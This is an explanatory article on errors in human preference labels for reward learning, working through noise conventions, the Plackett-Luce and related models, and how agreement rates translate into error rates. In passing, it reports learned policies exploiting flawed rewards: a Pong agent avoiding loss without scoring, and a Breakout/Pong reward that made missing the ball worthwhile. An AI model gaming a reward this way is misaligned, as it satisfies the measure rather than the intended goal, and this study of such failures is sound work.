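# Noisy human comparisons in reward learning, and the Plackett-Luce model of misranking

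## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what counts as a wrong label

Preference-based reward learning is a set of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from their comparisons of two or more options. A system then trains on the inferred goal instead of a hand-written score. Engineers use these methods when people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write a formula for it, such as when training a robot to scramble an egg or a chatbot to be helpful.

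Some human comparisons are wrong, and these errors affect what the system learns. The harm depends on how many errors there are and which options are confused. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the standard statistical model of such comparisons, most errors are between options of nearly equal quality, where picking the worse one does little harm. Experiments can test whether people err in this way and how many errors a learner can tolerate, but the results are hard to compare because researchers define errors in several ways.

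### From two clips to a trained robot

Much current work builds on the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). One of the paper's test tasks was Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to run forward. A program cuts the robot's movements into clips of one to two seconds and shows a person two of them, A and B. The person picks the better clip, says the two are equally good, or says they can't be compared. The program discards pairs that can't be compared and records each of the other answers as a preference label.

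The labels go to the reward model, a neural network that takes in what the robot senses and does at one moment and puts out a number, the predicted reward. Adding up these numbers over a clip gives the clip's score. The Bradley-Terry model, which is the Plackett-Luce model for two options, turns the difference between the two scores into a probability P that the person will pick A. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. For each pair, take the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual answer, take the logarithm, reverse the sign, and add up the results. In symbols, with y = 1 when the person chose A, y = 0 when the person chose B and y = ½ for "equally good":

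loss = − Σ [ y · ln P + (1 − y) · ln(1 − P) ]

Suppose P is 0.9 for some pair. A label for A then adds 0.11 to the loss, and a label for B adds 2.30. A wrong label on an easy pair matters to the fit because the loss is large when a label contradicts a confident prediction.

The last component is the policy, a second network that chooses the robot's movements. A reinforcement-learning algorithm changes it by trial and error so that it collects more predicted reward. The person's answers affect the policy only through the reward model. As the robot's behaviour changes, it produces new clips, the person labels some of them, and the reward model trains on the enlarged set. Policy training, labelling and reward-model training all run at the same time. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered labels only at the start of training, a policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid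 losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

The training required little human time. People typically took three to five seconds per label, and with 700 labels per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained the same way on the simulator's own reward. Earlier researchers had also learned from comparisons, but on small problems and with hand-coded features. In their review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) credit Christiano and colleagues with the first use of a deep neural network as the learned reward.

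Developers now train language models on comparisons as well. The two clips become two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores a whole answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual sequence: fine-tune a model on good examples, fit a reward model to labelled pairs, then use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward while a penalty keeps the language model near its starting point. For a pair with preferred answer w and rejected answer l, the loss is the one above in shorter form,

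loss = − ln σ( r(w) − r(l) ),

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues propose, drops the separate reward model. If a policy π is the best possible one for some reward r under that penalty, then r(answer) equals λ · ln[ π(answer) / π₀(answer) ] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π₀ is the starting model and λ sets the strength of the penalty (Rafailov and colleagues write it as β). Both answers share the prompt, so the extra term cancels in the difference r(w) − r(l), leaving only the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to each answer. Training can then lower the pairwise loss by changing the policy itself, so a wrong label acts directly on the language model's probabilities.

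### Four things that go by the name of noise

A preference label is wrong when it ranks the worse option above the better one. But it can be hard to say which option is better, and researchers use the word "noise" for at least four situations in which labels seem to be wrong.

The plainest kind of wrong label is a slip, as when a person sees that Ant runs better in clip A but presses the key for clip B. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reserves the term "annotation error" for labels given for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, misread instructions or a faulty interface. Better training and clearer guidelines reduce such errors. Misread instructions fit a little awkwardly in this group, since a person who misreads them once and applies the misreading all day will give labels that look consistent.

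People also contradict themselves without making a slip. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers to their own queries, one of them written with access to stored facts about the participant. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) connect this kind of inconsistency to decades of survey research. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave nearly unrelated answers, as if they had no opinion to report. Other respondents form an opinion on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the two cases differently. Someone who picks A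 on 75% of occasions may have a real but weak preference, and training on it is defensible. Someone with no preference supplies no information, however many labels they give. An annotator's labels can also drift over time, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the common sources of error in preference data.

People can also disagree because their tastes differ. One viewer likes a fast, lurching Ant and another a slow, steady one, and each would give the same answer tomorrow. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two collections of language-model comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators judged every pair. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers excluded pairs on which everyone had only a slight preference or none. The researchers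 read samples of these disagreements and attributed most of them to taste in such things as length, format and level of detail, or to prompts with two sensible readings. They conclude that annotator error explains only a minority. That seems broadly right, though the line between taste and error is not sharp. In 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones, one of the answers contained a mistake or was garbled, and an annotator who overlooked the mistake did err.

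In the fourth situation, the judge applies a different standard from the one the researchers had in mind. For the Ant task, Christiano and colleagues asked human judges to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright". Suppose Ant trots upright in clip A and slides a little further on its back in clip B. A judge who follows the instruction picks A, but a reward that mostly counts distance might favour B, which would make the label wrong by that reward. Yet the policy trained on human labels did significantly better on the simulator's reward than the policy trained on labels computed from that reward. The apparent errors helped, probably because staying upright is a step towards running well.

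Judging by a different standard can also do harm. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), contractors compared clips of video games. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score carries no penalty for dying, and the resulting policy was passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to miss the ball and get an easy hit on the restart. With language models, the problem is often that annotators interpret a single word of the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

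These four overlap, since people who apply different standards will also disagree, but the distinctions matter in practice. Asking the same person twice exposes wavering and many slips, but not a different standard, because a judge who always reads "helpful" as "informative" passes every consistency check. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, makes a related distinction between random and systematic variation. Unlike random variation, systematic variation has a structure that a model can learn, for better or worse.

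### Wrong by which standard

A noise rate is the share of preference labels that contradict a reference standard. The rate is meaningless unless the standard is known, and the available standards differ a good deal.

Robotics and game-playing researchers mostly use the simulator's reward to decide which label is correct, because it is exact, consistent and easy to consult. In the *B-Pref* benchmark (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), simulated teachers compare clips by their true total reward, and the researchers then corrupt the answers in controlled ways. But a person watching the clips may not judge by the simulator's reward, or even be able to. Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks originally included a penalty on large torques (twisting forces at the joints), which the researchers removed because viewers cannot see torque in a video. Had they kept it, some careful and correct judgements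 of the visible behaviour would have counted as errors.

Ibarz and colleagues found that policies trained on human labels scored worse than policies trained on computed ones. They named two causes specific to human labels, mislabelling and a mismatch between what the person wants and what the game scores. To measure the effect of mislabelling alone, they corrupted computed labels at set rates. In most games, an error rate of 5% to 10%, which they had observed in their contractors, made little difference. They therefore attributed much of the shortfall in Pong and Breakout to mismatched goals, and the shortfall in Montezuma's Revenge to both causes.

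Outside simulators there is no true reward to look up. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes checking annotators by comparing their labels with an expert's, or by showing them some items twice and comparing the two answers. The second method needs no expert, but the disagreement rate it gives is easy to mistake for the error rate. Suppose a person is wrong 20% of the time, independently each time and equally often on every pair. Two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so this person would contradict themselves in 32% of repeats. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also agreed with their earlier answers 68% of the time, although the independence assumption is surely too simple for them, and a second answer of "about the same" was also counted as a failure to agree.

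When several annotators judge each pair, the majority vote is usually taken as the correct label, so any dissenting label counts as an error. If five people split three to two over a matter of taste, 40% of the labels on that pair count as wrong, even though quite possibly nobody made a mistake. The majority also depends on which annotators are included. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from the data they studied, the majority judgment about harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) presents a more elaborate method, related to majority voting, that estimates the most plausible label for each pair and a reliability score for each annotator. This should help against careless annotators, though it may also rate someone with unusual but stable tastes as unreliable.

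A stronger language model is the cheapest reference for text, but it calls for the most suspicion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language-model judge was given both answers and the participants' stored facts. It matched the participants' choices only 59.6% of the time on pairs where they had called one answer much better. If that judge were the standard, about 40% of those choices would count as wrong, even though the participants were reporting their own clear preferences.

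### Ten percent random and ten percent flipped

Even with the reference settled, "10% noise" has two common meanings, and one is twice the other. The difference goes back to an adjustment that Christiano and colleagues made to their loss. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. Their reason was that human raters have some constant probability of error, one that does not fall to zero however far apart two clips are in quality. Ibarz and colleagues kept the assumption and wrote it out: in the loss, they replaced the predicted probability P with

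0.9 · P + 0.05.

The 0.05 is half of 10%, because a random choice between two clips lands on the better one half the time. If 10% of answers are random and the rest are right, only 5% are wrong. Rearranging the formula gives 0.95 · P + 0.05 · (1 − P), which describes a person whose answer flips with probability 5%. This is constant-flip noise, which reverses every label with the same probability, regardless of the quality gap (the difference in quality between the two options).

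The adjustment keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so a single label can add at most about 3.0 to the loss (the negative logarithm of 0.05). Without the adjustment, there is no upper limit. The 5% is the minimum error rate, not the total, because the Bradley-Terry model already allows for errors on pairs of similar quality, and the random answers add to those. Christiano and colleagues assumed the 10% figure and did not measure it. They say that their changes to the basic method helped in early experiments, but they did not include this change in the tests that removed components one at a time.

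Lee and colleagues used the other convention. Their "Mistake" teacher picks the clip with the higher true reward, then reverses its answer with probability 10%, so 10% of its labels are wrong. To produce the same error rate with random answers, one would have to replace 20% of the labels.

The gap between the conventions narrows when the labels already contain errors, as human labels do. If a share e of the labels is already wrong, replacing a random 10% of them with random labels leaves a share of 0.9e + 0.05 wrong. Flipping a random 10% leaves 0.8e + 0.1 wrong, because some flips correct existing errors.

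| Change to a random 10% of the labels | Share wrong if all were right before | Share wrong if 10% were wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer in place of the label | 5% | 14% |
| Label reversed | 10% | 18% |

In a simulator, the starting share of wrong labels is known to be zero, so the first column of results applies. An experimenter who adds noise to human labels usually doesn't know the starting share, so the amount added isn't even a lower bound on the true noise rate. That rate also depends on how many labels were already wrong and on the standard used to judge a label wrong.

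## The Plackett-Luce model and why errors gather where options are close

A reasonable first guess is that people rarely pick the worse of two clips when one is much better, but pick it almost half the time when the two are nearly equal. The Plackett-Luce model expresses this guess as a formula that uses the quality of each option and a single number for the judge's accuracy to calculate the probability of every possible ranking. We can use those probabilities to calculate the expected share of wrong labels and find which comparisons are most likely to be mislabeled.

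### From a single choice to a ranking

The model rests on Luce's choice axiom, a rule for single choices that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2019) states the axiom as follows: the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. Suppose a customer picks tea twice as often as coffee when a café offers only those two. If the café adds milk, the customer may pick both less often, but under the axiom must still pick tea twice as often as coffee. People break this rule in some situations, but where it holds, it tightly constrains the choice probabilities.

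To see why, take one option as a reference and let w_i, the "worth" of option i, be the odds of choosing i over the reference. The odds of choosing i over j are then w_i / w_j, and by the axiom they are the same in every set that contains both. The probabilities within a set S must add up to 1, so

P(choose i from S) = w_i / Σ w_j, with the sum over every option j in S.

Worth is positive, so one can always write it as exp(β · q), where q is the option's quality and β is the inverse temperature, which sets how sharply choices follow quality. The formula becomes

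P(choose i from S) = exp(β · q_i) / Σ exp(β · q_j).

At β = 0 every option is equally likely. As β grows, the best option's probability approaches 1. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that economists call this formula the logit model, and that neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists call it the softmax function.

Any set of positive worths fits the exponential if quality is defined as ln(w) / β, so the exponential by itself adds no assumption about people's choices. It adds one when quality is defined independently, for example as a simulator's reward. The logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another must then be proportional to the difference in their quality. A judge could obey Luce's axiom and still violate this. For example, speeding up from 1 to 2 metres per second may look like a bigger improvement than speeding up from 11 to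 12, even if the simulator's reward rises by the same amount.

Adding the same amount to every quality in the formula leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between qualities matter. Doubling every quality while halving β also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a value of β is meaningless without the scale on which quality is measured. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) divides quality by β, whereas the formula above multiplies quality by β, so a larger β in that paper means a noisier judge.

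A ranking needs one more assumption, which is that the judge fills the places from the top: first the best of all the options, then the best of those left, and so on, using the same choice rule each time. Luce called this the Ranking Postulate. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen, in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, note that the axiom and the postulate together imply the Plackett-Luce model. For options numbered in the order in which the judge ranks them, the probability of the whole ranking is the product of the successive choices:

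P(1, 2, …, n) = Π exp(β · q_k) / [exp(β · q_k) + exp(β · q_(k+1)) + … + exp(β · q_n)],

with the product over k from 1 to n − 1. The last place needs no factor, because only one option is left.

The statistician R. L. Plackett also derived this formula, which is why the model has two names. *The Analysis of Permutations* (Plackett, 1975) defined a wider family of distributions over rankings and applied it to voting data. The widest member of that family has r! − 1 parameters for r options, enough to fit any set of ranking probabilities. For ten options that is 3,628,799 parameters, while the Plackett-Luce model has nine (ten qualities, minus one because only the differences between them matter, with β absorbed into the scale). The model is therefore a strong assumption and could easily be wrong.

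Suppose a judge ranks three options under the Plackett-Luce model with β = 1, where A has quality 2, B has 1.8 and C has 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 6.05 and 1, which add up to 14.44. The judge puts A first with probability 7.39 / 14.44, or 51.2%, and then puts B ahead of C with probability 6.05 / 7.05, or 85.8%. The correct order has a probability of 43.9%, the product of the two. The probabilities of the other five orders are calculated the same way.

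| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C (correct) | 43.9% |
| B, A, C | 36.9% |
| A, C, B | 7.3% |
| B, C, A | 5.0% |
| C, A, B | 3.8% |
| C, B, A | 3.1% |

The judge gets the order wrong more often than right, but about two thirds of the wrong rankings only swap A and B, whose qualities differ by 0.2. The four rankings that put C above A or B have a combined probability of 19%.

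These probabilities depend on the judge ranking from the top down. If the judge instead removed the worst option first, choosing each option with probability proportional to exp(−β · q), and then removed the worse of the remaining two in the same way, the correct order would have a probability of 42% instead of 44%, and C would come last 77% of the time instead of 81%. The two procedures are identical when there are only two options, so we cannot tell from pairwise labels which one a person follows.

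### The same model as noise added to quality

People may not rank things one place at a time. They may form an overall impression of each option and sort the impressions, and the Plackett-Luce model describes this procedure equally well if the noise in the impressions has a particular shape. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank*, describe a judge who perceives each option's quality with an independent random error and sorts by perceived quality. With an inverse temperature of β, the perceived quality of option i is

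u_i = q_i + G_i / β,

where each G_i is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution. This is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, for which the probability of a value below g is exp(−exp(−g)). With β = 1 the error has a standard deviation of about 1.3. That is more than six times the gap between A and B but smaller than the gap between either of them and C, so noise often reverses A and B and less often lifts C above them.

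It is not obvious that sorting noisy impressions should give the same probabilities as choosing one place at a time. Khetan and Oh explain the equivalence with a change of variable. Replace each perceived quality u_i with

T_i = exp(−β · u_i).

A higher perceived quality u gives a smaller T, so ranking items by u from highest to lowest is the same as ranking them by T from lowest to highest. When the noise is Gumbel, the probability that T_i exceeds t is exp(−w_i · t), where w_i is again exp(β · q_i). So T_i follows an exponential distribution, which describes the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant rate, here w_i.

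The Plackett-Luce model can be pictured as a set of alarm clocks, one for each option, that ring at random times, with better options tending to ring earlier. The order of ringing is the ranking. If each clock has a constant rate, the probability that clock i rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is Luce's formula. The waiting times are then exponential, so if a clock has not rung yet, its remaining wait has the same distribution as at the start. After the first clock rings, the next to ring is therefore again a choice by Luce's formula among the remaining options. Multiplying the probabilities of these choices gives the Plackett-Luce product.

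Psychologists reached this result in stages. In 1927, L. L. Thurstone proposed that people compare noisy impressions, and he assumed that the noise was normally distributed (Gaussian). Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, recounts that Luce's 1959 book included a table showing that his theory and Thurstone's make almost the same predictions for pairs. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley later found that the two theories agree exactly, for sets of any size, if the noise is Gumbel. Yellott then asked whether other noise distributions would also work. For pairs they do, because a pairwise choice depends only on the difference between two errors, and more than one noise distribution gives the required distribution of differences. Once people also choose from sets of three, only Gumbel noise reproduces Luce's axiom. Training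 a reward learner only on pairs therefore only requires that the differences between errors have the right distribution, even if the errors themselves aren't Gumbel.

Yellott also offers a reason to expect Gumbel noise. Suppose a person may take one drink from a tray with a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and each drink is then replaced with k identical copies. It seems reasonable that the probability of taking coffee should stay the same, and Yellott proves that among models of Thurstone's type, only the Gumbel version guarantees this. Gumbel noise has this property because the best of k Gumbel impressions is itself Gumbel, with the same spread, but higher by ln(k) / β. Every drink gets the same boost, so the probabilities don't change. With Gaussian noise, the best of k impressions varies less as k grows, so the person's favourite drink would win more often just because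 there were more copies of every drink. Yellott's assumption is weaker than Luce's axiom and fairly persuasive, though it supposes that the person forms a separate impression of every identical copy.

A single ranking is always consistent because the judge forms one impression of each option and sorts those impressions. If the judge instead compares A with B, B with C and A with C separately, forming fresh impressions each time, the answers can form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. With the qualities in the example, this would happen about 11% of the time. Researchers often break rankings into pairs and treat every pair as a separate comparison because this is quick to compute. Khetan and Oh warn that the pairs are correlated, and that for partial rankings, in which some options remain unordered, using every pair can give wrong estimates of quality even with unlimited data.

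### How often the worse option wins

With two options, the product has a single factor, and dividing its top and bottom by exp(β · q_A) gives the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (q_A − q_B))).

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, before Luce's book, and Khetan and Oh trace the idea back further, to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. If the two options differ in quality by d, the probability of a misranking (choosing the worse one) is

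P(misranking) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · d)).

| β · d | Probability of a misranking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

This is gap-dependent noise, in which the probability of an error falls as the quality gap grows. A near-tie is a comparison whose gap is small relative to the judge's noise, so that β · d is well below 1. The judge does little better than guess in these comparisons. When the gap is large, each further unit of β · d divides the error probability by nearly e, or about 2.7. The error probability never reaches zero, but at β · d = 10 a judge would make only one error in about 22,000 comparisons.

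The formula also works in reverse. A judge who errs with probability e on pairs with gap d has an inverse temperature of

β = ln((1 − e) / e) / d.

For example, if someone picks the worse option 25% of the time when the gap is 2, then β = ln(3) / 2, or about 0.55. The model then predicts their error rate at every other gap, such as 37% at a gap of 1 and 10% at a gap of 4. The model is testable because a single measured error rate determines the whole curve.

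The loss functions for reward model training and direct preference optimization contain the same formula with β set to 1. This works because the scale of the scores isn't fixed in advance. If the data follow the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model fitted to enough labels will learn scores that differ by β · d. Its scores will therefore be more spread out when the labels come from a careful judge than when they come from a careless one, even if both judges agree about every option's true quality.

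### The noise rate depends on the questions

Because errors depend on the gap, a judge's error rate depends partly on which pairs the researcher asks about. Suppose β = 1, half the pairs have a gap of 0.5, and the other half have a gap of 3. The judge errs on 37.8% of the close pairs and 4.7% of the wide ones, so about 21% of all labels are wrong, and 89% of the wrong labels are on close pairs.

The same judge would get 34% of the labels wrong if 90% of the pairs were close, but only 8% wrong if 10% were close. A more careful judge with β = 2 would get 14% wrong on the original half-and-half mix. Someone who sees only the noise rates could easily mistake the 34% for carelessness, even though the same judge produced the 8%.

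This complicates comparisons between studies, and even between stages of one training run. A robot that has just begun to learn may produce some clips in which it falls over at once and others in which it moves a little, and these are easy to tell apart. Later, if most of its clips show competent running, a judge with the same β will make more errors. Some methods also choose pairs because the answer is hard to predict, which raises the noise rate if the difficulty comes from the options being close. The noise rate can therefore rise even if the people labelling are not getting tired.

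Uneven errors can also make researchers underestimate the noise rate when they measure it by asking the same question twice. If a judge errs with probability e on some pair, two independent answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). On the half-and-half mix, the judge would contradict their earlier answer on 47% of the close pairs and 9% of the wide ones, or 28% overall. A researcher who assumed the same error probability on every pair would solve 2e(1 − e) = 0.28 and estimate a noise rate of 17%, when the true rate is 21%. The estimate is too low whenever the error probability varies between pairs and never exceeds 50%, because the contradiction rate rises more slowly as the error probability approaches 50%.

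### What a misranking costs

Errors on near-ties are common but cheap. An error on a pair with gap d loses d of quality if someone then uses the option that the judge labelled as better. The expected loss per comparison is the gap multiplied by the probability of a misranking:

L(d) = d / (1 + exp(β · d)).

At d = 0 nothing is lost, since the options are equally good. For small gaps the judge is almost guessing, so the loss is about d / 2 and grows with the gap. For large gaps the error probability falls much faster than the gap grows, so the loss shrinks again. The peak is somewhere in between. To find it, write x for β · d and set the derivative of x / (1 + exp(x)) to zero, which gives

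1 + exp(x) − x · exp(x) = 0, or (x − 1) · exp(x) = 1.

The solution is x ≈ 1.28. At that gap the judge errs 22% of the time and the expected loss is about 0.28 / β. With β = 1, the expected loss is 0.19 at a gap of 0.5, 0.27 at a gap of 1, 0.24 at 2, 0.14 at 3 and 0.03 at 5. Expected loss is therefore highest for moderately hard comparisons, in which the judge usually picks the better option but the options differ enough for an error to matter.

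In the half-and-half mix, the close pairs had 89% of the errors but only 57% of the lost quality. The few errors on wide pairs made up the other 43%, because each one loses six times as much quality. The pattern is stronger when a judge picks the best of A, B and C in the earlier example. The judge wrongly picks B 42% of the time, losing 0.2 each time, and C only 7% of the time, losing 2 each time. The expected loss is therefore larger from choosing C (0.14) than from choosing B (0.08).

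The formula implies that a judge who follows the model loses at most 0.28 / β per comparison on average, however a researcher selects the pairs. Doubling β halves this limit. The limit covers only the loss from acting on each label directly. A reward model combines many labels, so correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh an error on one pair, but systematic errors can distort the scores of options that nobody compared.

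### Other assumptions about errors

Constant-flip noise reverses the judge's answers at the same rate on every pair. With a 21% flip rate, the half-and-half mix has the same noise rate as before, but half of the errors now fall on the wide pairs. The average loss per comparison rises from 0.17 to 0.37, and 86% of it comes from the wide pairs. The expected loss also grows in proportion to the gap, without an upper limit. An experiment that tests a learner with constant-flip noise therefore tests it against more harmful errors than the Plackett-Luce model would produce at the same noise rate.

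Real judges may make both kinds of error. Christiano and colleagues assumed this when they added a 10% chance of a random answer to the Bradley-Terry model. On the half-and-half mix with β = 1, adding those random answers raises the noise rate only from 21% to 24%, but it nearly doubles the error rate on wide pairs, from 4.7% to 9.3%. Wide pairs then account for most of the lost quality (59%, up from 43%).

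Thurstone's Gaussian noise makes much less difference. If the errors on A and B are independent and have standard deviations s_A and s_B, the probability of a misranking is

P(misranking) = Φ(−d / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, call the Gaussian version a probit likelihood and the Gumbel version a logit likelihood. When every option has the same amount of noise, as in Luce's comparison of the two theories, the curves are hard to tell apart. The table uses β = 1 and sets the Gaussian noise so that the two curves match as closely as possible, which requires a standard deviation of 1.7 for the difference between two errors.

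| Quality gap | Misranking, Plackett-Luce | Misranking, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, but Gaussian errors become rare much faster at large gaps. At a gap of 5, they are about four times rarer. Telling the two models apart would take a great many labels on easy pairs, and a few careless answers on those pairs would hide the difference. Researchers mostly choose between the models for convenience. Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2018) point out in *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* that the Plackett-Luce model is popular because its likelihood has a simple closed form that is quick to optimise.

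In the Gaussian formula, each option can also have its own amount of noise. Two pairs with the same gap can then have different error rates, which the Plackett-Luce model rules out. This would be useful if, say, people found a long, technical answer harder to judge than a short one.

Errors depend more sharply on the gap between two options if people have what Benavoli and Azzimonti call a limit of discernibility, an idea Luce proposed in 1956. A person with this limit cannot tell the options apart when the gap is below some threshold. If they have to answer and they guess, half of the labels below the threshold are wrong and none above it are. As the gap grows, the expected loss therefore rises steadily to half the threshold, then drops to zero once the gap passes the threshold. A person who can answer "equally good" need not make any errors.

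The Mallows model, another standard model of noisy rankings, ignores the quality of the options. It starts from a correct ranking and a probability p greater than one half. In Mao and colleagues' description, every pair of options is ordered correctly with the same probability p. If the resulting orderings form a cycle, they are all discarded and every pair is ordered again, until the orderings give a consistent ranking. Song and colleagues give an equivalent definition, in which the probability of a ranking falls by a constant factor for each pair in the wrong order. With two options there can be no cycle, so the model is constant-flip noise with a flip probability of 1 − p.

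With three or more options, discarding the circles makes errors less likely between options that are further apart in the correct ranking. This resembles gap-dependent noise, but it depends on the options' places in the ranking rather than their quality. In the example with A, B and C, setting p to 0.70 gives the correct order a probability of 43%, close to the 44% under the Plackett-Luce model, but the errors are distributed differently among the pairs.

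| Pair | Quality gap | Places apart | Misranking, Plackett-Luce | Misranking, Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 1 | 45% | 30% |
| B and C | 1.8 | 1 | 14% | 30% |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 12% | 19% |

Under the Mallows model, the judge is as likely to confuse B with C as A with B, although the quality gap between B and C is nine times as large. If C improved from 0 to 1.7, almost as good as B, the Mallows probabilities would not change, while the Plackett-Luce probability of confusing B and C would rise from 14% to 48%. The Mallows model may be a reasonable choice when only the order of the options is known, but Mao and colleagues consider its assumption rather strong for human rankings, because people can be more certain about the order of neighbouring options in one part of a ranking than in another.

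Researchers have also taken gap-dependent noise into account when choosing which questions to ask. In *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning*, Canal, Fenu and Rozell (2019) designed a system that asks people to rank several objects by their similarity to a reference object. They assume that the probability of each ranking depends only on the objects' distances from the reference, reasoning that people are likely to be less consistent about similar objects. To avoid using human effort on near-ties, the system looks for questions that a person could answer consistently but whose answers it cannot yet predict.

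## How often people misrank, and whether their errors follow the gap in quality

Under the Bradley-Terry model, one measured error rate determines the error rate at every quality gap. With real people, even one error rate is hard to measure, because most preference datasets have no correct answers to check the labels against. Researchers usually report how often two judges agree. The rate of disagreement usually overstates the share of wrong labels, though it can also understate it.

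### From agreement to error

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports two agreement rates from early language-model work. People agreed with the recorded preference 76% of the time in a 2020 summarization dataset, and annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time in a 2022 dataset of general instructions. Both rates compare one human judgement with another, which can also be wrong.

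Suppose every pair has a right answer. When two judges disagree, one of them is right and the other is wrong, so a disagreement rate of 27% means that at least 13.5% of the labels are wrong. The pairs on which both judges are wrong add a little more, and these look like agreement. If each judge errs independently with the same probability e on every pair, the agreement rate is

A = (1 − e)² + e²,

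and solving for an e below one half gives

e = ½ · [1 − √(2A − 1)].

Agreement of 73% therefore implies that each judge errs on about 16% of pairs. The first judge's error rate would be 27% if the second judge never made a mistake, because every disagreement would then be the first judge's error.

With gap-dependent noise, e varies from pair to pair. Write ē for its average and V for its variance. The general form is

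A = 1 − 2ē(1 − ē) + 2V, so ē = ½ · [1 − √(2A − 1 − 4V)].

V depends on β and on the mix of gaps in the dataset. As with repeated questions to one judge, the more e varies, the higher the error rate for a given agreement rate. For example, two equally good judges with β = 1 would agree 73% of the time and get 20% of their labels wrong if 47% of their pairs had a gap of 0.5 and the rest had a gap of 3.

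The error rate can't exceed the disagreement rate as long as nobody does worse than chance on any pair. The two rates are equal only if the judges are perfect on some pairs and choose at random on all the others.

| Agreement between two judges | Error rate if it is the same on every pair | Error rate if all errors are coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 16% | 27% |
| 76% | 14% | 24% |
| 81% | 11% | 19% |

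Both columns assume independent errors. Suppose instead that everyone misranks 10% of the pairs, perhaps because the worse answer contains a confident falsehood, and that the judges err independently and at a constant rate on the rest. Agreement of 73% would then imply an overall error rate of about 27%, and a larger share of deceptive pairs would imply a higher one. The error rate on the deceptive pairs is above 50%, which the Plackett-Luce model does not allow.

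Differences in taste have the opposite effect, since they produce disagreement without any error. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements they read to taste or to ambiguous prompts. If the same is true of the datasets behind the 73% and 76%, the true error rates are lower than those in the table. We can't tell from an agreement rate alone which of these effects is larger.

### Where the 19–37% figure comes from

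*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) states that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are noisy, meaning that they contradict a ground truth such as a domain expert's preference. It cites *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for comparing chatbots. The two percentages appear to come from subtracting that paper's human agreement rates, 81% and 63%, from 100%.

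If so, the figure is wrong in two ways. The MT-Bench judges were 58 people whom the researchers describe as expert-level, mostly graduate students and more skilled than average crowd workers. The numbers also measure how often these judges disagreed with each other, not how often they were wrong. If the judges' errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, 81% agreement implies that each judge errs on about 11% of pairs.

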